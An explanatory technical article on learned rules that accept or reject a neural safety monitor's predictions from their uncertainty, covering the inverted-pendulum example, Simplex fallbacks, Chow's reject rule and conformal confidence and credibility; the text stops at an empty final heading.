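# Learning rules that accept or reject a predictor's output from its uncertainty

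## What an accept-or-reject rule does

An accept-or-reject rule determines whether a system should act on each prediction from a machine-learning model, based on a measure of how uncertain the model is about that case. If the uncertainty is low enough, the system uses the prediction. Otherwise it discards the prediction and uses a slower or more cautious fallback. Such rules matter most where a wrong prediction can cause physical harm and nobody can check each one as it comes, as in vehicles or automatic insulin pumps. Machine-learning researchers also study this approach under the name "selective prediction".

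### A monitor for an inverted pendulum

Neural predictive monitoring is a small, well-documented example of the problem. A neural network predicts from the current state of a physical system whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) tests the method on six simulated systems. One is the inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a cart that a controller pushes back and forth to keep the rod upright.

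The pendulum's state consists of the rod's angle from the vertical and its angular velocity. Any angle beyond 45 degrees counts as unsafe. Bortolussi and colleagues sampled only states with the rod still inside the 45-degree limits, so the task is always to predict whether it will pass 45 degrees within the next 5 time units. Many states are easy to classify. For example, a rod that leans 40 degrees and swings outward at the highest sampled speed will cross the limit almost at once. The hard cases lie near the boundary between states that lead past 45 degrees and states that do not.

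The true answers come from an oracle, a slow but trusted procedure that labels states before the system goes into operation. The pendulum is deterministic, so a simulator can follow the single future of each state and check whether it enters the unsafe region. For systems with several possible futures, Bortolussi and colleagues used dReal, a solver that tries to prove either that some trajectory from a given state reaches the unsafe region or that none does. They label the state unsafe if dReal can prove neither.

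dReal is too slow to be a live monitor. It took about 1.5 minutes to label 100 states of one system and about 4 minutes for another, or 0.9 and 2.4 seconds per state. A real controller has far less time. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced a physical rotary pendulum with a safety monitor that ran every 2 milliseconds and a control task that ran every 4. The learned monitor of Bortolussi and colleagues needed between 1.4 and 31 milliseconds, including its accept-or-reject step, so some versions of it would also be too slow for that loop. Simulating a two-variable system once probably takes little computation, so the pendulum is the weakest case for replacing the oracle and is more useful as an illustration than as an application.

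### Predictor, uncertainty measure and rule

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) introduced this kind of network in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*. They trained small networks on states labelled by an oracle, and the networks could classify a state in about a millisecond. The networks were highly accurate, but no training method removes every error, and in operation there are no labels to show which answers are wrong.

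An obvious place to look for a warning is the network's own output. The last layer of a classification network commonly applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the raw score of each class and divides it by the sum over all classes, so that the results are positive and add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities, yet a network can give 0.99 to answers that turn out right much less often than 99 times in 100. In monitoring this matters a good deal: Bortolussi and colleagues report that the gap between the two class probabilities had proved a poor detector of errors in earlier experiments, because the network was overconfident on predictions that were wrong. They therefore compute the uncertainty separately, which gives the method three parts:

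- The predictor F takes a state x and outputs 1 if it classes the state as able to reach the unsafe region in time, and 0 if it classes the state as safe.
- The uncertainty measure u takes the same state and returns one or more numbers. It must be specific to that state, and it may not use the true label.
- The rule G takes those numbers and returns 1 for "reject" or 0 for "accept".

The decision on input x is G(u(x)). In the conformal version, u(x) is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 called confidence and credibility. Both come from comparing the new prediction with past examples whose labels the oracle has supplied. In the Bayesian version, u(x) is the mean and variance of the predictions from many plausible networks. G may be a threshold on one number or a curved boundary in the plane of both numbers.

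Bortolussi and colleagues define the ideal G as the one that minimises the probability that G(u(x)) differs from the correct value, which is 1 if F is wrong on x and 0 if F is right. This definition gives every mismatch the same weight, although in practice one kind is usually worse than another. Engineers can also have G target only certain errors, such as those in which F outputs "safe" for a dangerous state.

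G receives the uncertainty values u but not the state, so it treats any two states with the same values alike. If right and wrong predictions produce the same values of u, no choice of G can separate them. Both u and G are also specific to one trained network. Retraining F changes which predictions are wrong and what their uncertainty values are, so G has to be learned again.

### What happens after a rejection

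A rejection leaves the system without a usable prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues treat what the system does next as outside their method, but they mention that it could switch to a fail-safe mode or ask the oracle for the true answer.

The fail-safe option has a long history in control engineering as the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the components. A high-performance primary controller, which engineers may be unable to verify fully, normally runs the system. A monitor checks for imminent violations, and a switch can transfer control to a backup controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation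 Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models.

In a Simplex system, the learned predictor can trigger the switch to the backup. The system then switches if the predictor outputs "unsafe" or if the rule rejects the output, so a rejection changes what the system does only when the output was "safe".

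The backup controller can help only if it takes over early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states. If the backup takes over while the system is in this set, it is guaranteed to keep the system there, but the guarantee does not hold outside the set. Nesti and colleagues approximated the set for their pendulum with an ellipsoid around the upright position. Their monitor computes an index that is 0 at equilibrium and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The backup takes over when the index exceeds 1, and the neural controller returns once the index falls below 0.1. The monitor uses only the physical state. Nesti and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates as a possible additional trigger but did not test them.

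In the traditional simplex design, the backup controller stays in control forever after a switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They add a mechanism for switching back. Without one, a single needless rejection keeps the better controller out of use for the rest of the run.

Calling the oracle avoids that loss, because a correct prediction is kept after the check. But the system has to wait for the oracle's answer. A system with a control loop of a few milliseconds cannot do nothing for a second or two, so it would need the backup to take control while it waits. The oracle makes sense as the sole fallback only where the system can safely pause.

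### Four outcomes and three rates

Each prediction is either right or wrong, and the rule either accepts or rejects it. For the pendulum, Bortolussi and colleagues tested the conformal version on 10,000 states and averaged the results over five runs, retraining the network each time. They report that 99.55% of predictions were correct and that the rule rejected all 45 errors. It rejected 5.37% of predictions overall, so it also rejected about 492 correct predictions and accepted the other 9,463.

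| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction right | 9,463 | 492 (needless rejections) | 9,955 |
| Prediction wrong | 0 (missed errors) | 45 (detected errors) | 45 |
| Total | 9,463 | 537 | 10,000 |

Three rates summarise the table:

- The detection rate is the share of prediction errors that the rule rejects: 45/45, or 100%.
- The rejection rate is the share of all predictions that the rule rejects: 537/10,000, or 5.37%.
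- The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong: 0/9,463, or 0%.

Without the rule, the system would have acted on all 10,000 predictions and been wrong on 0.45% of them. The rule rejected all of those errors, but it also rejected about eleven correct predictions for each error it caught. It is unclear how reliable this result is, since each run had only 45 errors.

No single rate is enough to judge a rule. One that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. One that rejects 5.37% of predictions at random would catch between two and three of the 45 errors on average, and the accepted-error rate would stay at about 0.45%, because random rejection removes right and wrong predictions in equal proportion. The rates are tied together by a simple identity. If e is the predictor's error rate, d the detection rate and r the rejection rate, then

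accepted-error rate = e(1 − d) / (1 − r).

If the pendulum rule had detected only 90% of the errors at the same rejection rate, the accepted-error rate would have been 0.0045 × 0.1 / 0.9463, or roughly 5 in 10,000. This rate is low even though the rule would have accepted a tenth of all errors, mostly because the predictor is accurate.

The term "false negative" is ambiguous here, because both the predictor and the rule can produce one. Bortolussi and colleagues use it first for a dangerous state that the predictor classes as safe, and later for an error that the rule fails to reject. The first is better called a missed violation and the second a missed error. If the predictor outputs "safe" for a state from which the rod will pass 45 degrees, that is a missed violation. If the rule rejects the output, the backup takes over and the rod stays up, provided the state is still recoverable. If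 the rule accepts it, the missed violation is also a missed error, and the primary controller stays in charge as the rod moves towards the unsafe angle. An accepted false alarm is also a missed error, but a less serious one, because it only makes the backup take over unnecessarily.

The published pendulum figures do not divide the 45 errors into missed violations and false alarms. *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, the group's first paper on the method, by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, counted the two separately but did not include the pendulum. Phan and colleagues (2018) give a hint of the split. Their best pendulum network was 99.98% accurate on 10,000 test states and missed no violations, but they trained it on more states and with different software, so the 45 errors may not divide the same way. The papers also differ in which class they call positive. In most of them it is the dangerous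 one, but *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, by Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), reverses the labels, so a missed violation counts as a false positive.

### Why the method needs separate data sets

Labelled states do four jobs in this method, and a state that has done one of them is often spoiled for another.

Training fits the predictor to the states in the training set, so its errors tend to be fewer and its uncertainty lower on those states than on new ones. A rule learned from the same states would be based on too few errors and on uncertainty values unlike those it will be applied to later.

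The conformal measures show how unusual a new prediction is compared with the labelled examples in the calibration set. This comparison is fair only if the network was not trained on those examples.

The engineers train the rule, G, on the validation set. For each state in the set, they record the uncertainty values and whether the predictor was wrong. G learns to use the uncertainty values to distinguish the states where the predictor was wrong from those where it was right.

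The test set is used only to measure the finished predictor and rule. If engineers try several rules and keep the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck, and they need fresh states to measure how much.

For the pendulum, Bortolussi and colleagues labelled 20,000 states and assigned each to the training set with probability 0.7, which gives about 14,000 training states and 6,000 others. The 10,000 test states are separate. To save labels, the conformal version uses the same 6,000 states for calibration and validation. Each state's score would then be compared with a set that includes it, so the procedure removes that score before computing the state's confidence and credibility.

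An accurate predictor leaves the rule few errors to learn from in the validation set. At an error rate of 0.45%, 6,000 states contain only about 27 errors. The test states came from the same distribution as the rest, so the counts in the table describe states sampled that way. A pendulum in operation visits some states far more often than others, so the rule's rejection rate may differ from 5.37%.

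## Deciding what the rule must achieve

A rule that rejects more predictions catches more errors, but it also sends more correct predictions to the fallback. Before engineers can learn a rule from data, they must decide how many needless rejections they would tolerate to catch one more error. Designers of machines that read printed characters faced the same choice in the 1950s, and their answer is still the usual starting point.

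### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published an optimal rejection rule for character recognition in 1957. Chow worked out the rule's properties in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the prediction on a particular input is wrong. Accepting the prediction then costs p on average, and rejecting it costs c. Rejection is cheaper when

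p > c.

The total cost is the sum of the costs on individual inputs, so a rule that minimizes the cost on each input also minimizes the total. Costs in other units only need to be divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs €5,000 and a rejection costs €100, c is 0.02, and the rule rejects any prediction with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

For the pendulum, each prediction is either right or wrong, so p is the share of wrong predictions among states with the same uncertainty values.

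Chow gives an example with a single measurement and two equally common classes. Class A produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and class B produces values spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. Below 0.5 the answer must be A, and above 1 it must be B. Between 0.5 and 1, A is twice as likely as B, so the best answer is A, which is wrong a third of the time. This overlap contains 37.5% of all cases. A machine that always answers is therefore wrong in 12.5% of cases, while one that rejects the whole overlap is never wrong. The second machine rejects three cases for each error it avoids, which is worthwhile only if c is below 1/3.

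Under Chow's rule, no accepted prediction has an error probability above c, so the error rate among accepted predictions cannot exceed c. Chow also proved that when c is lowered slightly, each additional rejection removes about c errors on average. If c is 0.01, removing one more error takes about a hundred more rejections. This number grows as c falls, so the last few errors take the most rejections to remove.

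These results assume correct values of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This matters for a learned monitor because neither conformal confidence nor Bayesian variance is a probability of error, so engineers have to learn from labelled data how these measures relate to p.

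### Three ways to state the goal

Chow's formulation needs a figure for c, which is hard to supply when errors and rejections do different kinds of harm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare it with two alternatives that avoid the rejection cost. The "bounded-improvement" model caps the accepted-error rate and accepts as many predictions as it can under that cap. The "bounded-abstention" model sets a minimum acceptance rate and makes the accepted-error rate as low as possible. Chow's example shows how the results can differ:

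| Formulation | Engineers fix | Acceptance rate | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cost-based | Rejection cost of 0.2 | 62.5% | 0% |
| Bounded-improvement | Accepted-error rate of at most 5% | 73.5% | 5% |
| Bounded-abstention | Acceptance rate of at least 80% | 80% | 7.3% |

All the cases in the overlap are equally risky, so the rule can meet the 5% cap exactly only by accepting a random subset of them, about 29% in this example. To reach 80% acceptance, it has to accept about 47% of them. Random selection is rarely necessary when the risk varies smoothly across inputs.

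Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which rejects a prediction when its expected loss exceeds a threshold. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold. The result also holds for a suboptimal predictor, which is helpful because a monitor's rule has to work with whatever network the engineers have trained. Instead of exact error probabilities, the rule can use any score that ranks the inputs in the same order, provided that the engineers can set the threshold from data.

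The choice of formulation depends partly on what the developers have to show in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Stating a cost works well if errors and rejections can be measured in one unit, such as money or lost running time. A warehouse operator, for example, might know the price of both an unnecessary stop and a collision with a shelf. Costs are much harder to set for an artificial pancreas, where a missed violation means dangerously low blood sugar and a rejection might mean an alarm in the middle of the night. People will disagree about how many alarms are acceptable to prevent one episode of low blood sugar.

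An error cap is closer to the form of many safety requirements, which limit the rate of some dangerous event. But it limits only the average error rate. In Chow's example, the rule meets the 5% cap while accepting some predictions that have a 33% chance of being wrong, because the many certain predictions bring the average down. A safety case that needs every accepted prediction to be reliable should limit p directly, as Chow's rule does. Developers also need statistical methods to show from a limited number of labelled examples that a cap will hold on new ones.

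Fixing the acceptance rate makes sense when the fallback has limited capacity, for instance when an oracle can check only so many states an hour. On its own, a fixed acceptance rate is a poor basis for a safety case because it doesn't limit errors. It is better for developers to set the error cap first, then use the resulting acceptance rate to check whether the fallback could handle the rejections.

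A team that picks an error cap without stating a cost still picks a value of c implicitly, because each formulation ends in a threshold on expected loss. The 5% cap in Chow's example puts the threshold at 1/3, which treats one error as no worse than three rejections. If the team thinks an error is worse than that, the cap is too loose.

### The objective in the monitoring papers

For Bortolussi and colleagues, the ideal G has the lowest probability of a wrong verdict, with both kinds of mistake weighted equally. They state none of the three goals above.

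The pendulum results show the problem with this objective. The learned rule gave 492 wrong verdicts, all needless rejections. A rule that accepts everything would have given 45, one for each of the predictor's errors. By this objective, accepting every output is about eleven times better than using the learned rule.

The pendulum result follows from the objective itself. If a prediction has error probability p, accepting it is wrong with probability p and rejecting it is wrong with probability 1 − p. Under this objective, rejecting is therefore better only when p is above 1/2, which is the same as setting c to 1/2 in Chow's rule. Chow pointed out that with two classes such a rule never rejects anything, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 1/2. A real network does not always choose the more probable class, but if a group of its predictions were wrong more than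 half the time, engineers would do better to reverse those answers than to reject them.

The results in the group's first paper follow the same pattern. Across the five systems that Bortolussi and colleagues tested, the learned rules gave about 330 to 910 wrong verdicts per 10,000 states, while the predictors made 15 to 82 errors.

Bortolussi and colleagues warn that a rule that always gives the most common verdict will look accurate because errors are so rare, and they correct for this when they train G. With their tuning parameter at its neutral value of 1, a missed error on the pendulum counts about 221 times as much as a needless rejection. This weight is the ratio of right to wrong predictions, so it doesn't reflect the harm that either mistake causes. A more accurate predictor would raise it even if the consequences of an error stayed the same.

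A better objective gives the two mistakes different penalties. Let the penalty for a missed error be k times that for a needless rejection. On the pendulum, accepting everything then gives a total penalty of 45k, and using the learned rule gives 492. The rule lowers the total penalty only if k is greater than 492/45, or about 11. Chow's accounting gives a slightly higher threshold, about 12, because it also penalizes the 45 rejections that caught errors. In the first paper, the break-even value of k ranges from about 11 for the artificial pancreas to about 32 for a system of three water tanks, where the predictor made few errors and the rule still rejected 6% of its outputs.

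Whether 11 needless rejections is a lot depends on the system. If each one only means that a backup controller balances the rod for a moment, 11 are worth accepting to prevent a fall. If each one stops a production line for ten minutes, 11 stop it for nearly two hours. The same test results could therefore justify using the rule in the first system but not in the second.

Breaking even is also a low standard, since it only compares the learned rule with having no rule. A less strict rule might catch nearly all of the same errors with far fewer rejections, and whether it would be better also depends on k. So the developers have to state the costs, or at least their ratio, before they train the rule. If they cannot agree on a ratio, they can set an error cap and work out the ratio it implies.

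### Which errors to target

Some errors are also more serious than others. Bortolussi and colleagues describe missed violations as the most critical errors in safety applications, but their main experiments target errors of every kind. In the first paper, they learn separate thresholds for missed violations and false alarms, and reject a prediction if it fails either test. They suggest a stricter setting for missed violations where the consequences are severe, and a looser one for false alarms to reduce rejections.

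The best choice depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose that in a Simplex system, a missed violation has a loss of 1 and a switch to the backup has a loss of 0.02. A rejection matters only when the output is "safe", so the rule should reject "safe" outputs with more than a 2% chance of a violation, and there is no reason to target false alarms. Targeting them can be useful if rejected outputs go to an oracle, because it may find that the state is safe and prevent an unnecessary switch.

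In the Simplex case, rejecting a "safe" output has the same effect as raising an alarm. Engineers could get a similar result without a rejection rule by lowering the probability of danger at which the predictor outputs "unsafe". A separate rule is worth adding only if its uncertainty measure finds missed violations better than the network's own scores do. The poor results with softmax scores in earlier experiments are some evidence that it might, but a fair test would compare the two methods at the same number of switches to the backup.

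Targeting missed violations also has practical drawbacks. Confidence and credibility do not indicate which class the predictor chose, so a rule trained to catch missed violations will also reject "unsafe" outputs with similar values. Engineers can prevent this by applying the rule only to "safe" outputs. Getting enough examples of missed violations to train the rule is harder. For the artificial pancreas in the first paper, about 21 of the 51 errors in 10,000 test states were missed violations, so a validation set of 6,000 states would contain only about 12.

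### From rates to workload and risk

A rejection rate is a share of predictions, so its practical burden depends on how often the system makes them. Bortolussi and colleagues write that safety architectures call a predictive monitor "periodically and frequently". At ten predictions a second, a rejection rate of 5% means one rejection every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. At the same rate, a monitor that runs every 2 milliseconds, like the one on the rotary pendulum of Nesti and colleagues, would produce 25 rejections a second.

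Even at ten predictions a second, an oracle may be unable to keep up with the rejections. For the water tanks, the 2021 version of the conformal rule rejected 4.4% of predictions, and dReal took about 2.4 seconds to label a state. Each second of operation would create about 1.06 seconds of work for the oracle, so the queue would keep growing. For the cruise controller, the rule rejected 3.63% of predictions and labeling took 0.9 seconds per state, which would create about 0.33 seconds of work per second. The oracle could handle that load, but each answer would arrive nearly a second late.

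These averages don't show how the rejections are spread over time. A physical system changes little in a tenth of a second, so once it enters a region where the predictor is uncertain, the rule will probably reject several predictions in a row. A backup controller might then take over once for the whole series, so the system would switch controllers less often than the rejection rate suggests but stay under backup control for longer each time. Bortolussi and colleagues sampled their test states separately, so their results cannot show this. Engineers would need to simulate full trajectories to measure it.

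The limit on errors depends just as much on how often the system makes predictions. Official guidance on setting such limits for AI is recent, and some of the aviation guidance is still in draft. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, says in a 2026 paper that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. The agency's first regulatory proposal on AI opened for a three-month consultation in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA expects the proposed rules to "maintain the current level of safety". Developers still have to translate these principles into an error rate for a particular predictor.

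The conversion starts by dividing the number of dangerous errors the whole system can tolerate in an hour by the number of predictions it accepts in that time. A system that accepts ten predictions a second accepts 36,000 an hour. If its developer can tolerate accepting one missed violation in 1,000 hours, the limit is roughly 1 in 36 million predictions. The pendulum test had no missed errors, but its 10,000 states are far too few to show that a system meets that limit.

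The limit may be stricter than necessary, because a single missed violation does not always lead to harm. The monitor makes another prediction a tenth of a second later. If that prediction is correct, or the rule rejects it, the backup can still save the system as long as the state is recoverable. But the next state is nearly the same as the last, so the predictor may well repeat its mistake and the rule may accept it again. A developer who wants to relax the limit would have to measure how often one missed violation follows another.

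## Computing confidence and credibility with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for judging how well a possible label fits a new input by comparing the pair with earlier labelled examples. It works with almost any predictor and assumes little about the data. The monitor's confidence and credibility values come from this method.

### Where the two numbers come from

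Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) defined both numbers in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, building on the method in *Learning by Transduction* by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998). They used a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. To classify a new image, they added it to the training data with one possible label, retrained the machine, and then did the same with the other label. Training gives every example a number that is high if the example fits badly with the rest. If the new image had one of the highest numbers, the label they tried was probably wrong.

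Saunders and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The machine learned to tell eights from other digits using 500 images, and it misclassified three of 100 new ones. Its confidence in those three answers was 95%, 96% and 99%, but their credibility was only 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. They therefore suggested rejecting predictions with low credibility, with a higher threshold where mistakes do more harm. Three errors are very little evidence, and the paper does not report how many of the 97 correct answers also had low credibility.

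Retraining for every input and every label is far too slow for a monitor, since even the small pendulum network takes seconds to train. Bortolussi and colleagues use the inductive version of the method, which trains the network once and compares new states with a separate calibration set. The drawback, as Vovk (2012) points out in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, is that this version cannot use the calibration examples for training or the training examples for calibration.

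### The algorithm

The inductive method has six steps. The first three happen once, before the system goes into operation.

1. Split the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network on the training set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a label fits an input. Bortolussi and colleagues use α(x, y) = 1 − f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to label y on input x.
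3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true label. This gives q scores, α₁ to α_q.
4. When a new state arrives, compute a score α_y for each possible label y, since nobody knows yet which label is true.
5. Turn each of these scores into a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration examples that fit at least as badly:

   p_y = [ #{α_i > α_y} + θ · (#{α_i = α_y} + 1) ] / (q + 1)

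6. Choose an error level ε and form the prediction region, which contains every label whose p-value is greater than ε.

In the formula, # means "the number of", and the extra 1 stands for the new example, which always ties with itself. The factor θ, between 0 and 1, determines how much ties count, and setting it to 1 counts them in full. Drawing θ at random for each p-value gives a smoothed p-value.

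The method assumes that the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new example's score with its true label is then equally likely to take any rank among the q + 1 scores. With nine calibration examples and no ties, for instance, it has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest. The true label therefore has a p-value of ε or less with probability at most ε, so the prediction region leaves it out with probability at most ε. With smoothed p-values, this probability is exactly ε.

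### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set has only nine examples, with these scores:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90

The network classified eight of the nine correctly. It misclassified the other one, giving the true label a probability of only 0.10, so its score is 0.90.

For a new state, the network outputs "safe" with probability 0.97, so the score of "safe" is 0.03. Six calibration scores are higher than 0.03 and one is equal to it, so with ties counted in full the p-value is (6 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.8. The score of "unsafe" is 0.97, which is higher than every calibration score, so its p-value is (0 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.1.

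Credibility is the largest p-value, here 0.8. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. High credibility means the predicted label fits about as well as labels usually do, and high confidence means the alternative fits badly.

For another state, the network outputs "safe" with probability 0.55. The two labels score 0.45 and 0.55. Only the calibration score of 0.90 is higher than either of them, so both p-values are (1 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.2. This prediction has a credibility of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.8.

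In the first case, the prediction region contains only "safe" when 0.1 ≤ ε < 0.8. In the second, it contains both labels when ε < 0.2 and neither when ε ≥ 0.2, so no ε gives a single label. Conformal prediction normally fixes the error level and lets the size of the region vary. Confidence and credibility instead give the range of error levels at which the region contains exactly one label.

With nine calibration examples and ties counted in full, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so confidence cannot exceed 0.9. With 6,000 examples, the limit is about 0.9998. Tie-breaking also matters more in a small set. In the first case, a random θ would put the p-value of "safe" anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

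### How to read confidence

*Neural Predictive Monitoring*, by Bortolussi and colleagues, informally but wrongly describes confidence as "the probability that a reachability prediction" matches the true answer for that state, which is the natural way to read the word.

Confidence can be misleading, as the pendulum example shows. Only errors have scores above 0.5, and the 6,000 calibration states would contain about 27 of them. If the network gives each of the two labels a probability of 0.5 for a new state, both p-values are 28/6,001, or 0.47%, and the confidence is 99.5%. A user who mistook confidence for a probability would think the prediction almost certain to be right, even though the network gives both labels the same probability. With that calibration set, no prediction could have a confidence much below 99.5%.

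Later in the same paper, Bortolussi and colleagues write that the probability of a correct prediction is "at most" the confidence. Even if this were true, an upper bound would be of little use to a safety engineer, who needs a lower bound.

As *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) correctly explains, if a prediction with a confidence of 99% or more is wrong, an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred. When a prediction is wrong, the true label is one the predictor did not choose, so its p-value is no larger than the second-largest p-value. At a confidence of 99% or more, the second-largest p-value is at most 1%, and true labels get p-values that low at most 1% of the time.

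The guarantee limits how often a prediction is both highly confident and wrong, but not the share of highly confident predictions that are wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of at least 99%, and that 10 of those 20 are wrong. Half of the highly confident predictions are then errors, but these errors make up only 1% of all predictions, which the guarantee allows.

Similar reasoning applies to credibility, which can never be lower than the p-value of the true label. Gammerman and Vovk note that credibility is therefore at or below ε with probability at most ε. If the data are exchangeable, a rule that rejects predictions with a credibility of 5% or less will reject at most 5% of all predictions on average. This bound helps in planning the capacity of a fallback, but it does not measure how many errors the rule will catch.

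The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% overall error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. If 5% of pendulum states lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe and all the errors occur there, a 1% overall error rate means a 20% error rate near the boundary, where the monitor matters most.

A guarantee for each individual state would be much better, but Vovk proved that no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions. If a method's prediction regions had to contain the true label with probability 1 − ε at almost every point of a continuous state space, for any data distribution, they would have to include each label with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every point. For small ε, nearly all regions would contain both "safe" and "unsafe".

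Nor does ε limit the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose a monitor accepts only regions with a single label. A region with both labels is never wrong, so the errors fall on the remaining predictions. At ε = 5%, for example, about 50 of 1,000 regions will leave out the true label. If 200 regions contain both labels and none is empty, those 50 errors all fall among the 800 accepted predictions, which is 6.25%. Bortolussi and colleagues used a formula for this adjustment in an early version of their method:

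accepted-error rate = (ε − share of empty regions) / share of single-label regions.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a network with a fixed calibration set, the formula is only approximately correct, and only when that set is large.

### The same ranking as softmax

With two classes and a score of 1 − f_y, confidence and credibility contain no information about a prediction beyond the network's own output. Let m be the probability that the network gives to the label it chooses, so m is at least 0.5. The chosen label has a score of 1 − m and the other label has a score of m. With ties counted in full,

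credibility = (#{α_i ≥ 1 − m} + 1) / (q + 1)

confidence = 1 − (#{α_i ≥ m} + 1) / (q + 1).

As m rises, the first count can only grow or stay the same, and the second can only shrink or stay the same. Both measures therefore rise with m, in steps. The gap between the two softmax probabilities is 2m − 1, so it rises with m too. Four predictions, compared with the nine calibration scores above, show the pattern:

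| Probability of chosen label | Softmax gap | Credibility | Confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The conformal measures can give the same value to two predictions with different softmax probabilities, but they never reverse their order. The only exception is noise from random tie-breaking, which can swap predictions that are nearly equal. Any threshold on confidence, credibility or both is therefore equivalent to some threshold on m. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9999 to a wrong answer and 0.99 to many right answers, all of these measures will reject the right answers first.

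The equivalence also means that a state unlike anything in the training set will have high credibility if the network gives one label a probability of 0.9999. So credibility computed with this score doesn't indicate how likely a state is to come from the same distribution as the training data. Bortolussi and colleagues describe it that way, which is a common interpretation.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject a prediction. They treat an empty region as a sign of novelty, because no label fits, and a region with two labels as a sign of ambiguity, because both fit. In the two-class softmax case, both kinds of region only indicate that m is low. When m is 0.5, both p-values are close to the network's error rate on the calibration set. Predictions with m near 0.5 therefore produce only empty regions if ε is above that rate, and only two-label regions if ε is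 below it.

Vovk's experiments with a spam filter fit this account. He used a score that ranks labels by estimated probability and set ε to 5%, close to the filter's own error rate. Each of eight runs, on different random splits of the data, produced either double regions or empty ones, but never both.

### How the comparison with softmax was made

The equivalence is hard to reconcile with Bortolussi and colleagues' claim that conformal measures overcome the weakness of the softmax gap. The claim rests on a comparison in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, a 2019 chapter by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues that describes a preliminary version of the method.

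They plotted the test predictions for three systems, first by confidence and credibility and then by the gap between the two class probabilities. From the plots, they judged the gap "not sufficiently discriminative", especially for a model of a spiking neuron. They also chose the conformal threshold by eye from the plotted test points, ignoring the colors that marked which predictions were wrong. They did not choose a threshold for the gap or report how many errors it would catch at the same rejection rate.

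The rule in the chapter accepts a prediction if ε is at least the p-value of the other label and below the credibility. The results were:

| System | Chosen ε | Rejection rate | Errors rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spiking neuron | 0.000175 | 4.78% | 31 of 31 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.000167 | 0.84% | 7 of 7 |
| Cruise controller | 0.000170 | 0.55% | 5 of 6 |

Each calibration set had 6,000 examples, so a single example adds 1/6,001, or about 0.0001666, to a p-value. All three values of the threshold ε are just above this number. Apart from the effects of random tie-breaking, the rule therefore accepted a prediction only if the other label had a higher score than all 6,000 calibration examples.

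The score of the other label is m, the probability the network gave its answer. The highest calibration score is the probability the network gave its most confident mistake in the calibration set, if it made any. So the rule rejected every prediction in which the network was less confident than it had been in that mistake. Engineers could apply the same rule directly to the network's output, with practically the same predictions rejected and errors caught.

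The plots probably looked different because conformal prediction changes the scale. An accurate network gives most of its answers probabilities very close to 1, so their points bunch together on a plot of the softmax gap. Credibility is a p-value, which depends on ranks, so it spreads the same points out. This can make a threshold easier to see, and perhaps easier for a learning algorithm to find, but it doesn't change the order of the predictions.

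The poor results with the softmax gap therefore do not show that confidence and credibility are better at finding errors. Conformal prediction gives these two values a meaning that raw softmax values lack, since a p-value of 1% has a known frequency under exchangeability. But later versions of the monitor learn their rule from labelled errors, and that rule does not depend on this meaning.

### What breaks the equivalence

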